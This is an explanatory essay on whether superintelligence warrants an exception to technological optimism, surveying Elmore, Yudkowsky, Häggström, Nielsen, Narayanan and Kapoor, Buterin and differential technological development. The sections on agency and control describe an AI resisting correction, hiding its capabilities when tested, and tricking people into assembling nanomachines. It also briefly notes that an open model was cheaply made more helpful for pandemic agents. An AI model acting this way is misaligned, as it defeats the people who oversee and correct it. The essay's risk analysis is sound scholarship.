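A common reply to warnings about AI is that people have feared every new technology and have usually been wrong. Holly Elmore, an American campaigner for a pause in AI development, argued in July 2023 that this reply depends on a "bucket error". Anna Salamon, who teaches reasoning skills, coined the term for treating separate ideas as if they were one. In her example, a little girl who wants to be a writer thinks that writers can always spell, so when someone points out a misspelling, she bursts into tears and denies it.

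Elmore's first premise is that technologies have very little in common. The term covers controlled fire, ploughs, hair clips, computer viruses and the glucose monitors that keep people with diabetes alive. Technologies tend to increase what people can do, but their effects differ so much that the average effect is a poor predictor of any one technology's effect.

She then argued that optimists calculate the average from an incomplete list. They leave nuclear bombs and chemical weapons out of technology's record by counting them as weapons, although governments have banned or restricted them and the world has not fallen behind as a result. Her last premise is that people could just as accurately call AI a weapon or, once it becomes fully general, an alien mind, and those categories suggest different forecasts. She concluded that people should ask in detail how something more intelligent than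 humans could harm them. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks technology is generally bad cannot use that belief to predict what AI will do.

Elmore also answered the objection that the world has never ended before by pointing out that most species that ever lived have gone extinct, and that if humans had too, nobody would be here to know it.

The premise about weapons shows only that governments can restrict a few technologies and keep the benefits of the rest, but the exception requires no more than that. Elmore herself thinks technological progress as a whole has done more good than harm, even counting the bombs.

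One commenter agreed with most of Elmore's post but defended "technological progress is good" as a default, comparing it to the rule that lying is bad. Lying is sometimes right, but the rule is usually correct, and it helps people remember to demand strong evidence before breaking it. The commenter also suspected that many people are biased against new technologies, though they happily use those that were new ten years ago, and that this bias affects how they see AI. The commenter thought nobody had given a good argument that ordinary business incentives would lead to catastrophe by default.

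Another reader replied that someone could think AI has a 90% chance of turning out wonderfully and still consider a 10% chance of catastrophe much too high, because a catastrophe would be so hard to reverse. The defender of the default agreed that the risk was too high, and supported safety research and careful regulation. The default is about how often technologies turn out well, but a decision about AI also depends on how bad the worst outcome is and whether anyone could recover from it.

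A third commenter went further than the defender, arguing that nobody can test a machine that does not exist yet, so the only rational course is to judge it by the record of all technology. They compared building superintelligence to having a bone marrow transplant that kills up to 66% of patients when going without it kills all of them. That comparison works only if going without superintelligence is fatal, which it might be for people now alive who would otherwise die of old age, but is not for humanity.

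Elmore is right that nobody can work out AI's prospects from the history of ploughs and vaccines, but her argument is not evidence that AI is dangerous. Anyone who wants an exception for AI still has to give reasons specific to it.

### What surveys can and cannot confirm

Yudkowsky and Soares have described their own enthusiasm for technology, but it is harder to know whether other people worried about AI share it. No published survey seems to have asked AI safety researchers or supporters of a halt about nuclear power, genetic engineering and economic growth. The closest evidence comes from surveys of people who read LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, and related blogs. LessWrong's largest survey, in 2016, drew 3,083 responses, according to *2022 Survey Results*, though many people skipped questions.

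Most of those readers favoured genetic engineering. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reported that 85.5% would modify their own child to prevent an inheritable disease and 67.8% would do so for improvement, such as higher intelligence. Only 5.2% rejected improvement outright. The question gave a lower risk of schizophrenia as one example of improvement, which probably raised support for it. Of 1,641 respondents, 74% felt positive or mostly positive about other people genetically improving their children. On automation, 81% of 1,523 respondents said that the "end of work" would be a good thing.

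The respondents were less bold about cryonics than the movement's reputation suggests. About half thought it worked in principle, but only 2.9% had signed up or were finishing the paperwork. The share was also 2.9% in the much smaller 2022 survey, which had 186 responses.

In the 2016 survey, 271 people (17.2%) chose unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, placing it behind engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The published totals do not show how those 271 answered the other questions, but only 84 people in the whole survey refused genetic improvement. Even if all 84 were among the 271, at least 69% of those most worried about AI did not refuse it. However, people can worry about AI without wanting a halt, and hardly anyone was calling for one in 2016.

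More recent surveys have the same limitation. *ACX Survey Results 2025* had 5,975 participants, drawn from readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that is popular with the same community. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* found that 43% of these readers were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, while 35% had little or no worry. Its author relied heavily on AI to write the analysis and told readers to be suspicious of it. Even if the figures are accurate, the opinions of such a divided readership don't show what people who hold the exception think.

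The evidence about growth is even thinner. Effective altruists, who try to find how to do the most good with limited money and time, supply much of AI safety's funding and staff. In Asterisk's *The EA-Progress Studies War Is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue*, an advocate of technological progress complained that they rarely discuss the public's lack of enthusiasm for science and technology. That is different from accusing them of lacking enthusiasm themselves.

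Some supporters of a halt do distrust technology in general. Elmore noted that some people are wary even of AI that works as intended, because they fear that more convenience and artificiality will alienate us further from our humanity. They can campaign alongside Yudkowsky and Soares for now, since they all want development to stop, but they would disagree about what should happen during the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans made smarter through enhancement to solve alignment, and an ally who opposes human enhancement would rule that out.

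## What is said to set AI apart from other dangerous technologies

People who want an exception for superintelligence have pointed to at least seven features that set it apart from other inventions: scope, irreversibility, agency, opacity, self-improvement, generality and the immaturity of the field. A good criterion for the exception would exclude electricity, which the same people welcome, and narrow AI, systems that do one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Superintelligence is harder to distinguish from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, molecular nanotechnology and mirror life.

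Mirror life means organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made any. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then infect people, animals and plants with little to stop them. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria unless strong evidence showed they would be safe.

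### Bill Joy's longer list

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wanted to give up other technologies as well as AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology differ from earlier threats such as bombs because their products, including robots and engineered microbes, can copy themselves. He added that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas individuals or small groups might misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone.

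Joy considered building defences but rejected the idea. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, but Joy thought it could attack the biosphere, much as an immune system can attack its own body. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

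Self-replication describes what is frightening about pathogens, mirror bacteria and runaway nanomachines well, but it fits AI less well. Computer worms also copy themselves, and Joy acknowledged that at worst they take down a network. The danger from a superintelligence would come from what its copies did. The criterion also covers all of biology, and Joy did not want to give all of it up. He thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if developed with care. He never said exactly where to draw the line, and Max More, in his reply *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, took him to be renouncing all three fields and everything associated with them.

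Some of Joy's reasons had nothing to do with safety. He doubted that near-immortality was the best utopia to aim for, and suspected that his grandmother, a nurse, would have found it arrogant to design a robotic "replacement species", a view close to the hubris charge. He also thought a breakthrough in making machines that assemble objects atom by atom was quite likely within 20 years, but it still has not happened.

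### Scope and irreversibility

Yudkowsky and Soares set AI apart mainly because they believe superintelligence would put everyone's life at risk. In his 2023 Time article, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, Yudkowsky stressed that the dead would include children who had not chosen the risk.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that has started to open, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the companies, the driver asks the passengers first. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) calls for democratic consent rather than the agreement of every person, because technological progress would stop if everyone affected by a large engineering project had a veto. This is a good reason to base the exception for AI on scope, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, rather than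 on consent.

The potential to kill everyone sets advanced AI apart from electricity and narrow AI, but mirror life and self-replicating nanomachines share it. Engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons may too, though some researchers doubt that either could kill everyone. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Even if these rough personal estimates are right, AI is only about three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause such a catastrophe, which is a poor basis for treating it as a separate category.

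Irreversibility does little to set AI apart from other dangerous technologies, because any technology that could kill everyone could do irreversible harm. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) distinguished existential risks from personal, local and endurable ones, and named both nanotechnology and machine intelligence as sources of existential risk. The criterion mainly separates AI from nuclear war, which might kill billions of people but leave survivors to rebuild. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, drew this contrast in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He thought a superintelligence that turned against humanity might well leave no survivors, and that even people on Mars might not be safe.

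### Agency

Buterin's remark about Mars assumes that an AI would look for survivors. Yudkowsky had made agency central in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He argued that AI does not belong on the same graph as progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy, because "sufficiently tall skyscrapers do not potentially start doing their own engineering." An AI with a goal might also read a plan for containing it and find a way around it, which a virus cannot do even though it mutates and spreads.

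In Yudkowsky's example of such a route, the AI works out which proteins would do certain jobs, emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, and pays or tricks someone into mixing the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a crude nanomachine, which the AI uses to build better ones. Yudkowsky guessed that this would take about a week and that a smarter mind would probably find something better. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes, which is close to the first step. It has never attempted the other steps because it has no goals in the world, which suggests that agency matters more than skill at chemistry.

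Häggström argues that an AI might resist correction even if nobody wanted it to, because almost any final goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and acquires resources. A capable AI is therefore likely to adopt those aims too. Agency also undermines safety testing. Fermi did not have to worry that his reactor was concealing its radioactivity, but a model clever enough to know that it is being tested may hide what it can do, so developers can trust the results only if they already know that it will not deceive them.

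Agency alone is too broad a criterion, since a program that books flights also pursues a goal and tries another airline when the first is full. It may also be too narrow, because it would exclude an obedient AI that people could misuse. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) wishes people would worry less about a malevolent AI taking over and more about misuse. He argues that if an AI could use some ability to conquer the world, a person with an obedient AI could probably use the same ability to do great damage.

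### Opacity and an immature field

Civil engineers can promise that a bridge will carry at least 30 tons because they choose a design they understand and add a safety margin. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky contrasted them with alchemists, who expected a series of chemicals to turn lead into gold without knowing why it should. He feared that researchers would build an AI from algorithms that happened to work and believe it would be friendly, despite poorly understanding the whole system. Deep learning has largely confirmed his description of the method, whether or not his prediction of disaster comes true.

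AlphaFold and spam filters are opaque too, and opacity isn't limited to computing. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone discovered how it worked. The field's immaturity isn't distinctive either, since electrical engineering was immature in 1880 and the study of mirror life is immature now.

These two criteria differ from the rest because more research could remove them, which is why the exception includes the words "under present conditions". Yudkowsky would like somebody to build a superintelligence that its makers fully understood, even though it would still be an agent with power over everyone's life.

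### Self-improvement and generality

Good argued that machines could design better machines, which no bomb or microbe can do. Yudkowsky compared this process to the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor, because progress would grow without outside help once each improvement led, on average, to more than one other. He added that the fastest human neurons fire only about 1,000 times a second, and that physics would permit a brain a million times as fast, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

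Speed alone doesn't set AI apart from nuclear weapons, which detonate in far less than 31 seconds. Self-improvement is more distinctive, but nobody has measured the ratio for AI, and sceptics can reasonably say that it might stay below one. The danger also doesn't depend on self-improvement, since an AI that had stopped improving would still be a threat if it was already much more capable than everyone trying to control it.

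Nielsen puts more weight on generality. He argues that deep understanding of nature always has both good and bad uses. Relativity and quantum mechanics, for example, led to modern medicine and computing but also to nuclear weapons. Superintelligence would speed up understanding in every field at once. To show why that worries him, he imagines asking an all-knowing oracle for a "recipe for ruin", instructions with which a bright teenager could destroy the world in a month for $10,000. Whether such a recipe exists depends on physics, not on AI. As a loose precedent, bacteria evolved modern photosynthesis about 2.4 billion years ago, and the oxygen they released probably poisoned much other life. If such recipes exist, humanity may have survived only because it doesn't know enough to find them, but a superintelligence might know enough.

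Nielsen concedes that it might not find them either, because human knowledge is so far from complete. He also grants that no amount of thinking can replace experiments in a field like medicine, where the facts depend on accidents of evolution.

Like AI, electricity is general and can be dangerous. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, notes that an electricity market without any rules would cause unacceptable pollution and death, yet nobody calls supporters of regulation "electricity doomers". AI's generality also means that halting it would give up more benefits. In a draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that AI could solve other existential risks, and warned that people who underestimated it might overlook their best hope of survival.

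### Which combination picks out superintelligence

The table applies each criterion to the same cases. The last column describes the superintelligence that its critics expect, built with current methods.

| Criterion | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Mirror life | Molecular nanotechnology | Electricity | Narrow AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could kill everyone | Doubtful | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | No | No | Yes |
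| No recovery from the worst case | Doubtful | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | No | No | Yes |
| Plans against correction | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Makers cannot read its workings | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Improves its own design | No | Evolves | Evolves | No | No | No | Probably |
| Useful for almost everything | No | No | No | Largely | Yes | No | Yes |
| Immature science | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |

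Scope and agency together separate superintelligence from everything else in the table. Scope and generality together almost do the same. They have the advantage of covering an obedient superintelligence in the wrong hands, but they might also cover nanotechnology that could make almost any object.

Enhanced humans, who are missing from the table, are a harder case. A person whose intelligence had been raised far above the human range could also plan against correction and might endanger everyone. Yudkowsky accepted in 2006 that this would be a global catastrophic risk, and he warned that such a person might go mad because the brain is so easy to disturb. Yet he and Soares now hope that enhanced humans will solve alignment. Their best reply is that a kind person already has human values, whereas the makers of an AI have to work out how to put them in. That is a sensible reason to prefer enhanced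 humans, but it depends on a prediction about motives, and the criteria about power and danger do not distinguish enhanced humans from AI.

### Pathogens as a second exception

People who make an exception for AI have reason to restrict some other technologies too. Anyone who rejects gambling with the whole species should also object to making mirror bacteria and to some experiments that could produce a pandemic virus. The scientists who warned about mirror life argued in the same way that nobody should build it until there is good evidence that it is safe.

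The dangers of AI and engineered pathogens also overlap. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the spread of AI systems skilled in virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. A government that wanted to control engineered pathogens might therefore need to control some kinds of AI well short of superintelligence.

Soares therefore oversimplifies when he calls superintelligence his one important caveat. It would be more accurate to say that he and Yudkowsky follow a general rule against building anything that could plausibly kill everyone until people know how to control it. This makes their position more consistent, since a rule that applied only to AI would look like special pleading. But it also brings them closer to Joy's view, and critics can fairly ask how many other technologies the rule will come to cover.

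Making an exception for AI would still mean giving up far more than the other exceptions do. Halting the development of more capable general AI would sacrifice benefits in almost every field, whereas biologists can keep nearly all of medicine without creating mirror bacteria. A halt to AI therefore needs a stronger case than a ban on a few experiments does.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The criteria show what would set superintelligence apart if anyone built it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that the idea makes sense as people usually conceive it. They reject the picture of AI as a separate agent that determines its own future. They do not mean that AI is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, although both transformed society.

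Narayanan and Kapoor begin with the delay between inventing a method and changing the world with it. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, and people and institutions then have to learn to use them. In a slide presentation, Narayanan gives the example of language models, which companies built into code editors and individuals have used to create simple apps. Learning to use the products takes longest, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's main economic and social effects to take decades.

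In their argument about control, they divide intelligence into capability and power, or the ability to change the world. They think people can limit an AI's power even as its capability grows, using ordinary methods from engineering and security such as audits, fail-safes, and giving each program access only to what its task requires. In passages quoted by the technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they therefore recommend resilience to shocks of all kinds and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turned out to be normal. They do not oppose AI regulation in general, and a reviewer for the online law journal Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

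Yudkowsky had challenged the distinction between capability and power in his 2008 chapter. People who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, he wrote, talk "as if guns had grown on trees". Humans started with poor claws and teeth and gained power over every other animal through invention. But that took many thousands of years and a great deal of material, and an AI's owners could withhold both. They may not want to, because companies make AI agents more useful by giving them access to email, money and the internet.

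Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about diffusion covers decades, and their original essay dates from April 2025, so it is too early to test the forecast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they argued that the popularity of chatbots does not refute them, because instant access to a tool does not mean people have worked it into their lives.

Narayanan and Kapoor never predicted that AI capabilities would stall, but rapid progress on demanding work makes it harder to dismiss superintelligence by calling far-superhuman ability incoherent. Häggström cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that the length of the tasks AI models can complete has grown exponentially. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians,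 and AI has since helped to settle open research problems.

The evidence about control is mixed. Häggström granted in August 2025 that no model released by then had caused a society-wide disaster, but he thought this was mostly because none had been capable enough to seriously strain the companies' safety tests. He also cited laboratory findings of seriously misaligned behaviour in current systems, despite their developers' efforts to remove it. An optimist can read these findings as ordinary engineering catching faults before they do much harm, but a pessimist can reply that the faults persisted despite those efforts and that a more capable model might hide them.

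Slow diffusion is also less reassuring than it sounds. It limits how quickly hospitals and banks adopt AI, but it would not hold back a system that escaped its developers or a terrorist with a capable model. AI companies, which are the most likely to use AI to build better AI, adopt their own tools at once. The blogger oliviahelens similarly argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that a gradual impact would not make AI continuous with earlier inventions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan and Kapoor allow that machines able to replace people in much of what they do may arrive over a few decades.

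Yglesias thinks most so-called AI optimists are sceptics about superintelligence. He is probably right, so many of them could accept every criterion in the table and still see no need for an exception, because they don't expect anything to meet those criteria.

### How small a risk deserves attention

If nobody can show whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, people have to decide how likely that must be before they act. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argued that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was replying to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with present risks.

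Other fields routinely apply Price's principle. Emergency departments accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. By the same logic, he argued, setting aside the risk from AI requires much stronger evidence than taking it seriously. He estimated that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights and offered that rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from an AI that threatened the species.

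The obvious objection is that this reasoning can justify any fear if the feared harm is large enough. Häggström takes the objection seriously, though he shares Price's concern. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Including the 10^16 future people in one of Bostrom's conservative estimates raises the figure to 10 billion. With Bostrom's largest estimates, even a probability of 10^-30 yields trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, so anyone who followed the arithmetic would never leave the house. The problem is similar to Pascal's Wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs every earthly cost.

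Häggström refuses to rely on tiny probabilities. He puts the current risk from AI in double-digit percentages, which he considers unacceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would tolerate a 2% chance of extinction, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström replies that such a limit cannot apply separately to each new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

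Price's principle is a sound reason to investigate a risk, but it does not establish that anyone should stop work. A halt could also be catastrophic, by becoming permanent or by depriving people of help against another existential risk, and the same low threshold should apply to those possibilities. Since both halting and continuing could lead to disaster, people have to compare the probabilities.

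Before the first nuclear test, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Joy reports that a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million, about 30 times Price's limit. But the physicist Edward Teller later said that further work had let him rule the danger out entirely, so a rule requiring more certainty would only have delayed the test. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody has a precise, confirmed theory that could rule out the danger from AI in the same way. A strict limit could therefore delay superintelligence for a very long time even if it were safe.

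### Technologies that governments have restricted

Joy's favourite precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally because they would take great effort to invent but would then be easy for terrorists and hostile states to copy. International treaties banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and secretly built up an enormous biological weapons programme. The United Nations did not adopt the American plan of 1946 to put nuclear weapons under international control, and the arms race followed.

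Nielsen is more hopeful about everyday hazards. Governments have restricted asbestos and leaded petrol, and an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, largely dealt with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry could find substitutes for these, but nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that would offer the same benefits. Companies and armies would therefore have much more to lose by giving it up.

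Joy recognised that his three technologies would be harder to police than nuclear weapons, because their civilian and military uses are difficult to separate. In 2008 Yudkowsky was blunter about plans that a single defector could ruin. "Unanimous strategies are unworkable," he wrote, "but it does not stop people from proposing them." He would not argue for restrictions on supercomputers, since "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". He compared the spread of computers to people putting enriched uranium in cars before anyone had thought of the chain reaction.

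He now proposes the kind of restriction he then dismissed. It has become partly more practical, because the most capable systems need vast numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count more easily than ordinary computers. But Nielsen warns that ideas improve and computing gets cheaper, so a small group can soon build what once took a large company. Governments could police AI somewhat as they police uranium while AI still needs huge data centres, but after that they would face Joy's problem of controlling knowledge.

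## Speeding up protective technology and delaying dangerous technology

Someone who likes most technology but fears some of it can try to change the order in which inventions arrive. In 2002 Bostrom named this policy "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. People who favour it can be cautious about one invention and still want more research in general.

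Bostrom arrived at the policy because he doubted that bans would work. He thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, especially one that needs no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach might be fatal if nanomachines could copy themselves in the wild. Governments and funders can at least affect how fast each technology develops, and sometimes which comes first.

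Bostrom later generalised this premise as the "technology completion conjecture". He proposed that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could give them. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, illustrates the idea with Leonardo da Vinci, who imagined flight by airscrew a few centuries before anyone built a helicopter. Even if the conjecture is true, the order in which technologies arrive matters. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have prevented the massive epidemics in the Americas.

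Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, doubts that the course of invention is so fixed. The number of possible designs grows exponentially, so he expects nobody will ever invent most of them. Sandberg agrees about individual machines but thinks the important question is whether people can achieve a given end by some means. The policy is compatible with both views, because it requires only that profitable technologies are hard to suppress forever and easier to speed up or delay.

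### Vaccines and clean air before cheap pathogens

Bostrom gave the example of speeding up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Suppose each person who catches a new virus would infect three others. If most buildings already have good filters and ventilation, that number might fall by half, to 1.5. If rapid tests, masks and staying at home then prevent 40% of the remaining infections, it falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. A single case would lead to fewer than one new case in the tenth round of infection, compared with about 59,000 if each person infected three others.

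The filters have to be installed before an outbreak, because fitting out millions of buildings takes years and ten rounds of infection might take only a couple of months. Vaccine platforms also have to be ready beforehand. These are standard manufacturing methods in which only the genetic sequence changes from one disease to the next, so a laboratory with a tested platform can start work as soon as somebody publishes the new virus's sequence. Both technologies would be useful against natural diseases even if nobody designed a pathogen.

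Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines how protective technology might stop a new virus in 2042. Pocket air testers can detect the virus a day after scientists sequence it, and open-source instructions for a vaccine follow within weeks. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if infected. The disease, which might have been five times worse than Covid, disappears in two months.

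The other half of the policy, delaying cheap pathogen design, is harder. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, an AI model of genomes, without any viruses that infect animals, plants or other organisms with complex cells, so the model was very bad at generating viruses that infect humans. But Nielsen thinks anyone could almost certainly undo this by training the published model on the missing viruses. Gene therapists have a good reason to do so, since they need viruses that enter human cells and evade the immune system. Nielsen also cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent only a few hundred dollars making an open language model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Such safeguards may not delay dangerous technology for long, so protective technology has to arrive quickly.

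### Safety technologies, defences and substitutes

For years this idea circulated mainly among people who worried about existential risk. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues tried to bring it to a wider audience in *Differential technology development* (2022). When they announced the draft, they said they knew of no earlier academic article that set out the principle comprehensively. They distinguished technologies that increase risk from safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes.

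A safety technology changes the dangerous thing itself, as carbon capture does with a coal power station. A defensive technology protects people from a danger without changing it, as air filters do with a virus. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does compared with coal. For AI, alignment would be a safety technology, and software without exploitable flaws would be a defensive technology. Substitutes might include narrow AI or cleverer humans.

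Solar power is the best evidence that the policy can work. Sandberg notes that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped, after decades of support from people who wanted an alternative to fossil fuels. Engineers could improve solar panels without making coal more dangerous, but it is harder to develop protective technology for AI without also making AI more dangerous.

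### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin gave the policy a political purpose in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, he was replying to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and to the growing accelerationist movement. Buterin called his position "d/acc", where the "d" could stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential (extracts in Nielsen 2023, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*).

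Bostrom included surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it would help governments enforce rules. But Buterin distrusts protection that depends on a powerful central authority, since that authority may become the danger. His model is Switzerland, which is easy to trade with and hard to invade. He therefore wants tools such as open-source vaccines and secure software that people can use without trusting whoever is in charge.

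Buterin is an unusually clear example of a technological optimist who makes an exception for AI. He thinks that delaying technology in general by even a decade would be extremely harmful, but that AI is fundamentally different because it is a new type of mind that could overtake ours. He doesn't want to give up superintelligence. In the 2023 essay he proposed that companies build AI tools rather than highly autonomous agents, and that people gradually connect themselves to those tools until the superintelligence combines humans and machines.

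### Making humans smarter first

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhanced humans to the AI systems that some companies hope to use as alignment researchers. Enhanced humans would replace only those systems, not everything that superintelligence could do.

One method of raising human intelligence is to select among embryos conceived by in vitro fertilisation, or to edit an embryo's genes. A single edit would do little, because intelligence depends on a great many genetic variants with tiny effects. The children would also have to grow up, and someone conceived in 2027 would not be doing original research until about 2050. Even if the method worked at the first attempt, it would require a halt to AI development of more than twenty years.

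Brain-computer interfaces could help adults, so they might arrive sooner. But the best-known trials helped paralysed people to move cursors or produce speech, which is very different from making a healthy mathematician cleverer. Copying a human mind into a computer is further off. In 2024, researchers published the first complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A working copy would also require more than a map of the connections. Nobody can give a reliable date for this method.

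A halt to AI development might even slow down work on enhancing human intelligence, the proposed substitute for AI. AI trained on biology could help researchers understand the genetics of intelligence or interpret signals from the brain, but Yudkowsky has said he would give up an exemption for such systems if it complicated a ban.

Enhancement could also go wrong. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) accepts that it may help people against a rogue superintelligence, but warns that it could create new opportunities for misuse, such as companies or governments using brain implants to influence the people who have them. Nielsen later added that greater human ability could speed up the race to invent powerful things, including weapons. Copied minds could reproduce almost instantly, as Bostrom pointed out, so they would share much of what makes AI hard to control.

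Genetic enhancement is the safest of these methods largely because it is slow. Society would have years to notice if something was wrong with the first few hundred people. But the method is also too slow to be useful without a halt that lasts for decades.

### Judging a technology before it exists

The policy requires someone to judge in advance which inventions are protective. Sandberg gives examples of people getting such judgments wrong. Hiram Maxim thought his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers used it to develop a stealth bomber.

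People who understand a technology sometimes still disagree about whether it is defensive. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) gives the example of President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. It sounds defensive, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Nielsen has also heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive.

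Superintelligence is the most awkward case, because Bostrom's 2002 paper put it among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help build defences against nanotechnology. Nielsen objected that it might help attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as differential development, and wonders whether their answer depends on which danger they are discussing. Yet he has come to think it plausible that superintelligence will be essential for defence. The principle of differential development therefore doesn't settle whether to make an exception for AI, since Bostrom in 2002 and Yudkowsky today could both endorse it and still disagree completely about what to build next.

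Sandberg thinks prediction is most reliable when the danger is part of what defines a technology, as with nuclear weapons, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. It is least reliable for general-purpose technologies, and AI is an extremely general one. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the journal version of the work by Sandbrink and his co-authors, concluded only that foresight and control over timing were "sometimes viable".

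Even careful laboratories can misjudge a harmful project. If 50 of them decide independently, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking the project safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg notes that the same arithmetic helps protective projects, because only one funder has to recognise a good idea. This is a reason to expect more success from speeding up protection than from asking everyone to hold back.

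### Whether anyone will pay for protection

In essays from 2024 to 2026, Nielsen asks what determines the "supply of safety". He thinks companies provide plenty of it when their customers would suffer immediately and visibly without it. Airlines are the best example, with deaths per passenger down by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Companies provide too little when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution.

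Protection against pandemics often benefits people who don't pay for it. A café owner who installs air filters pays the whole bill, while much of the benefit goes to the customers' families and colleagues. There is some private interest. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin, reported that the company Entrepreneur First had started a programme for founders of defensive technology businesses. But Nielsen compares pandemic protection to fire safety, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014. Much of that spending came from building codes and public services, which people would not have bought individually. Securing the world against engineered viruses could be just as expensive, and governments would probably have to require it.

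Companies do pay for much of alignment, because customers want AI systems that follow instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common alignment technique, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. This reduces offensive and dangerous output, but it also makes the model a better product. Nielsen argues that most alignment work at the leading companies therefore speeds up AI, and with it the discovery of dangerous technologies, which even a fully obedient original model could not prevent.

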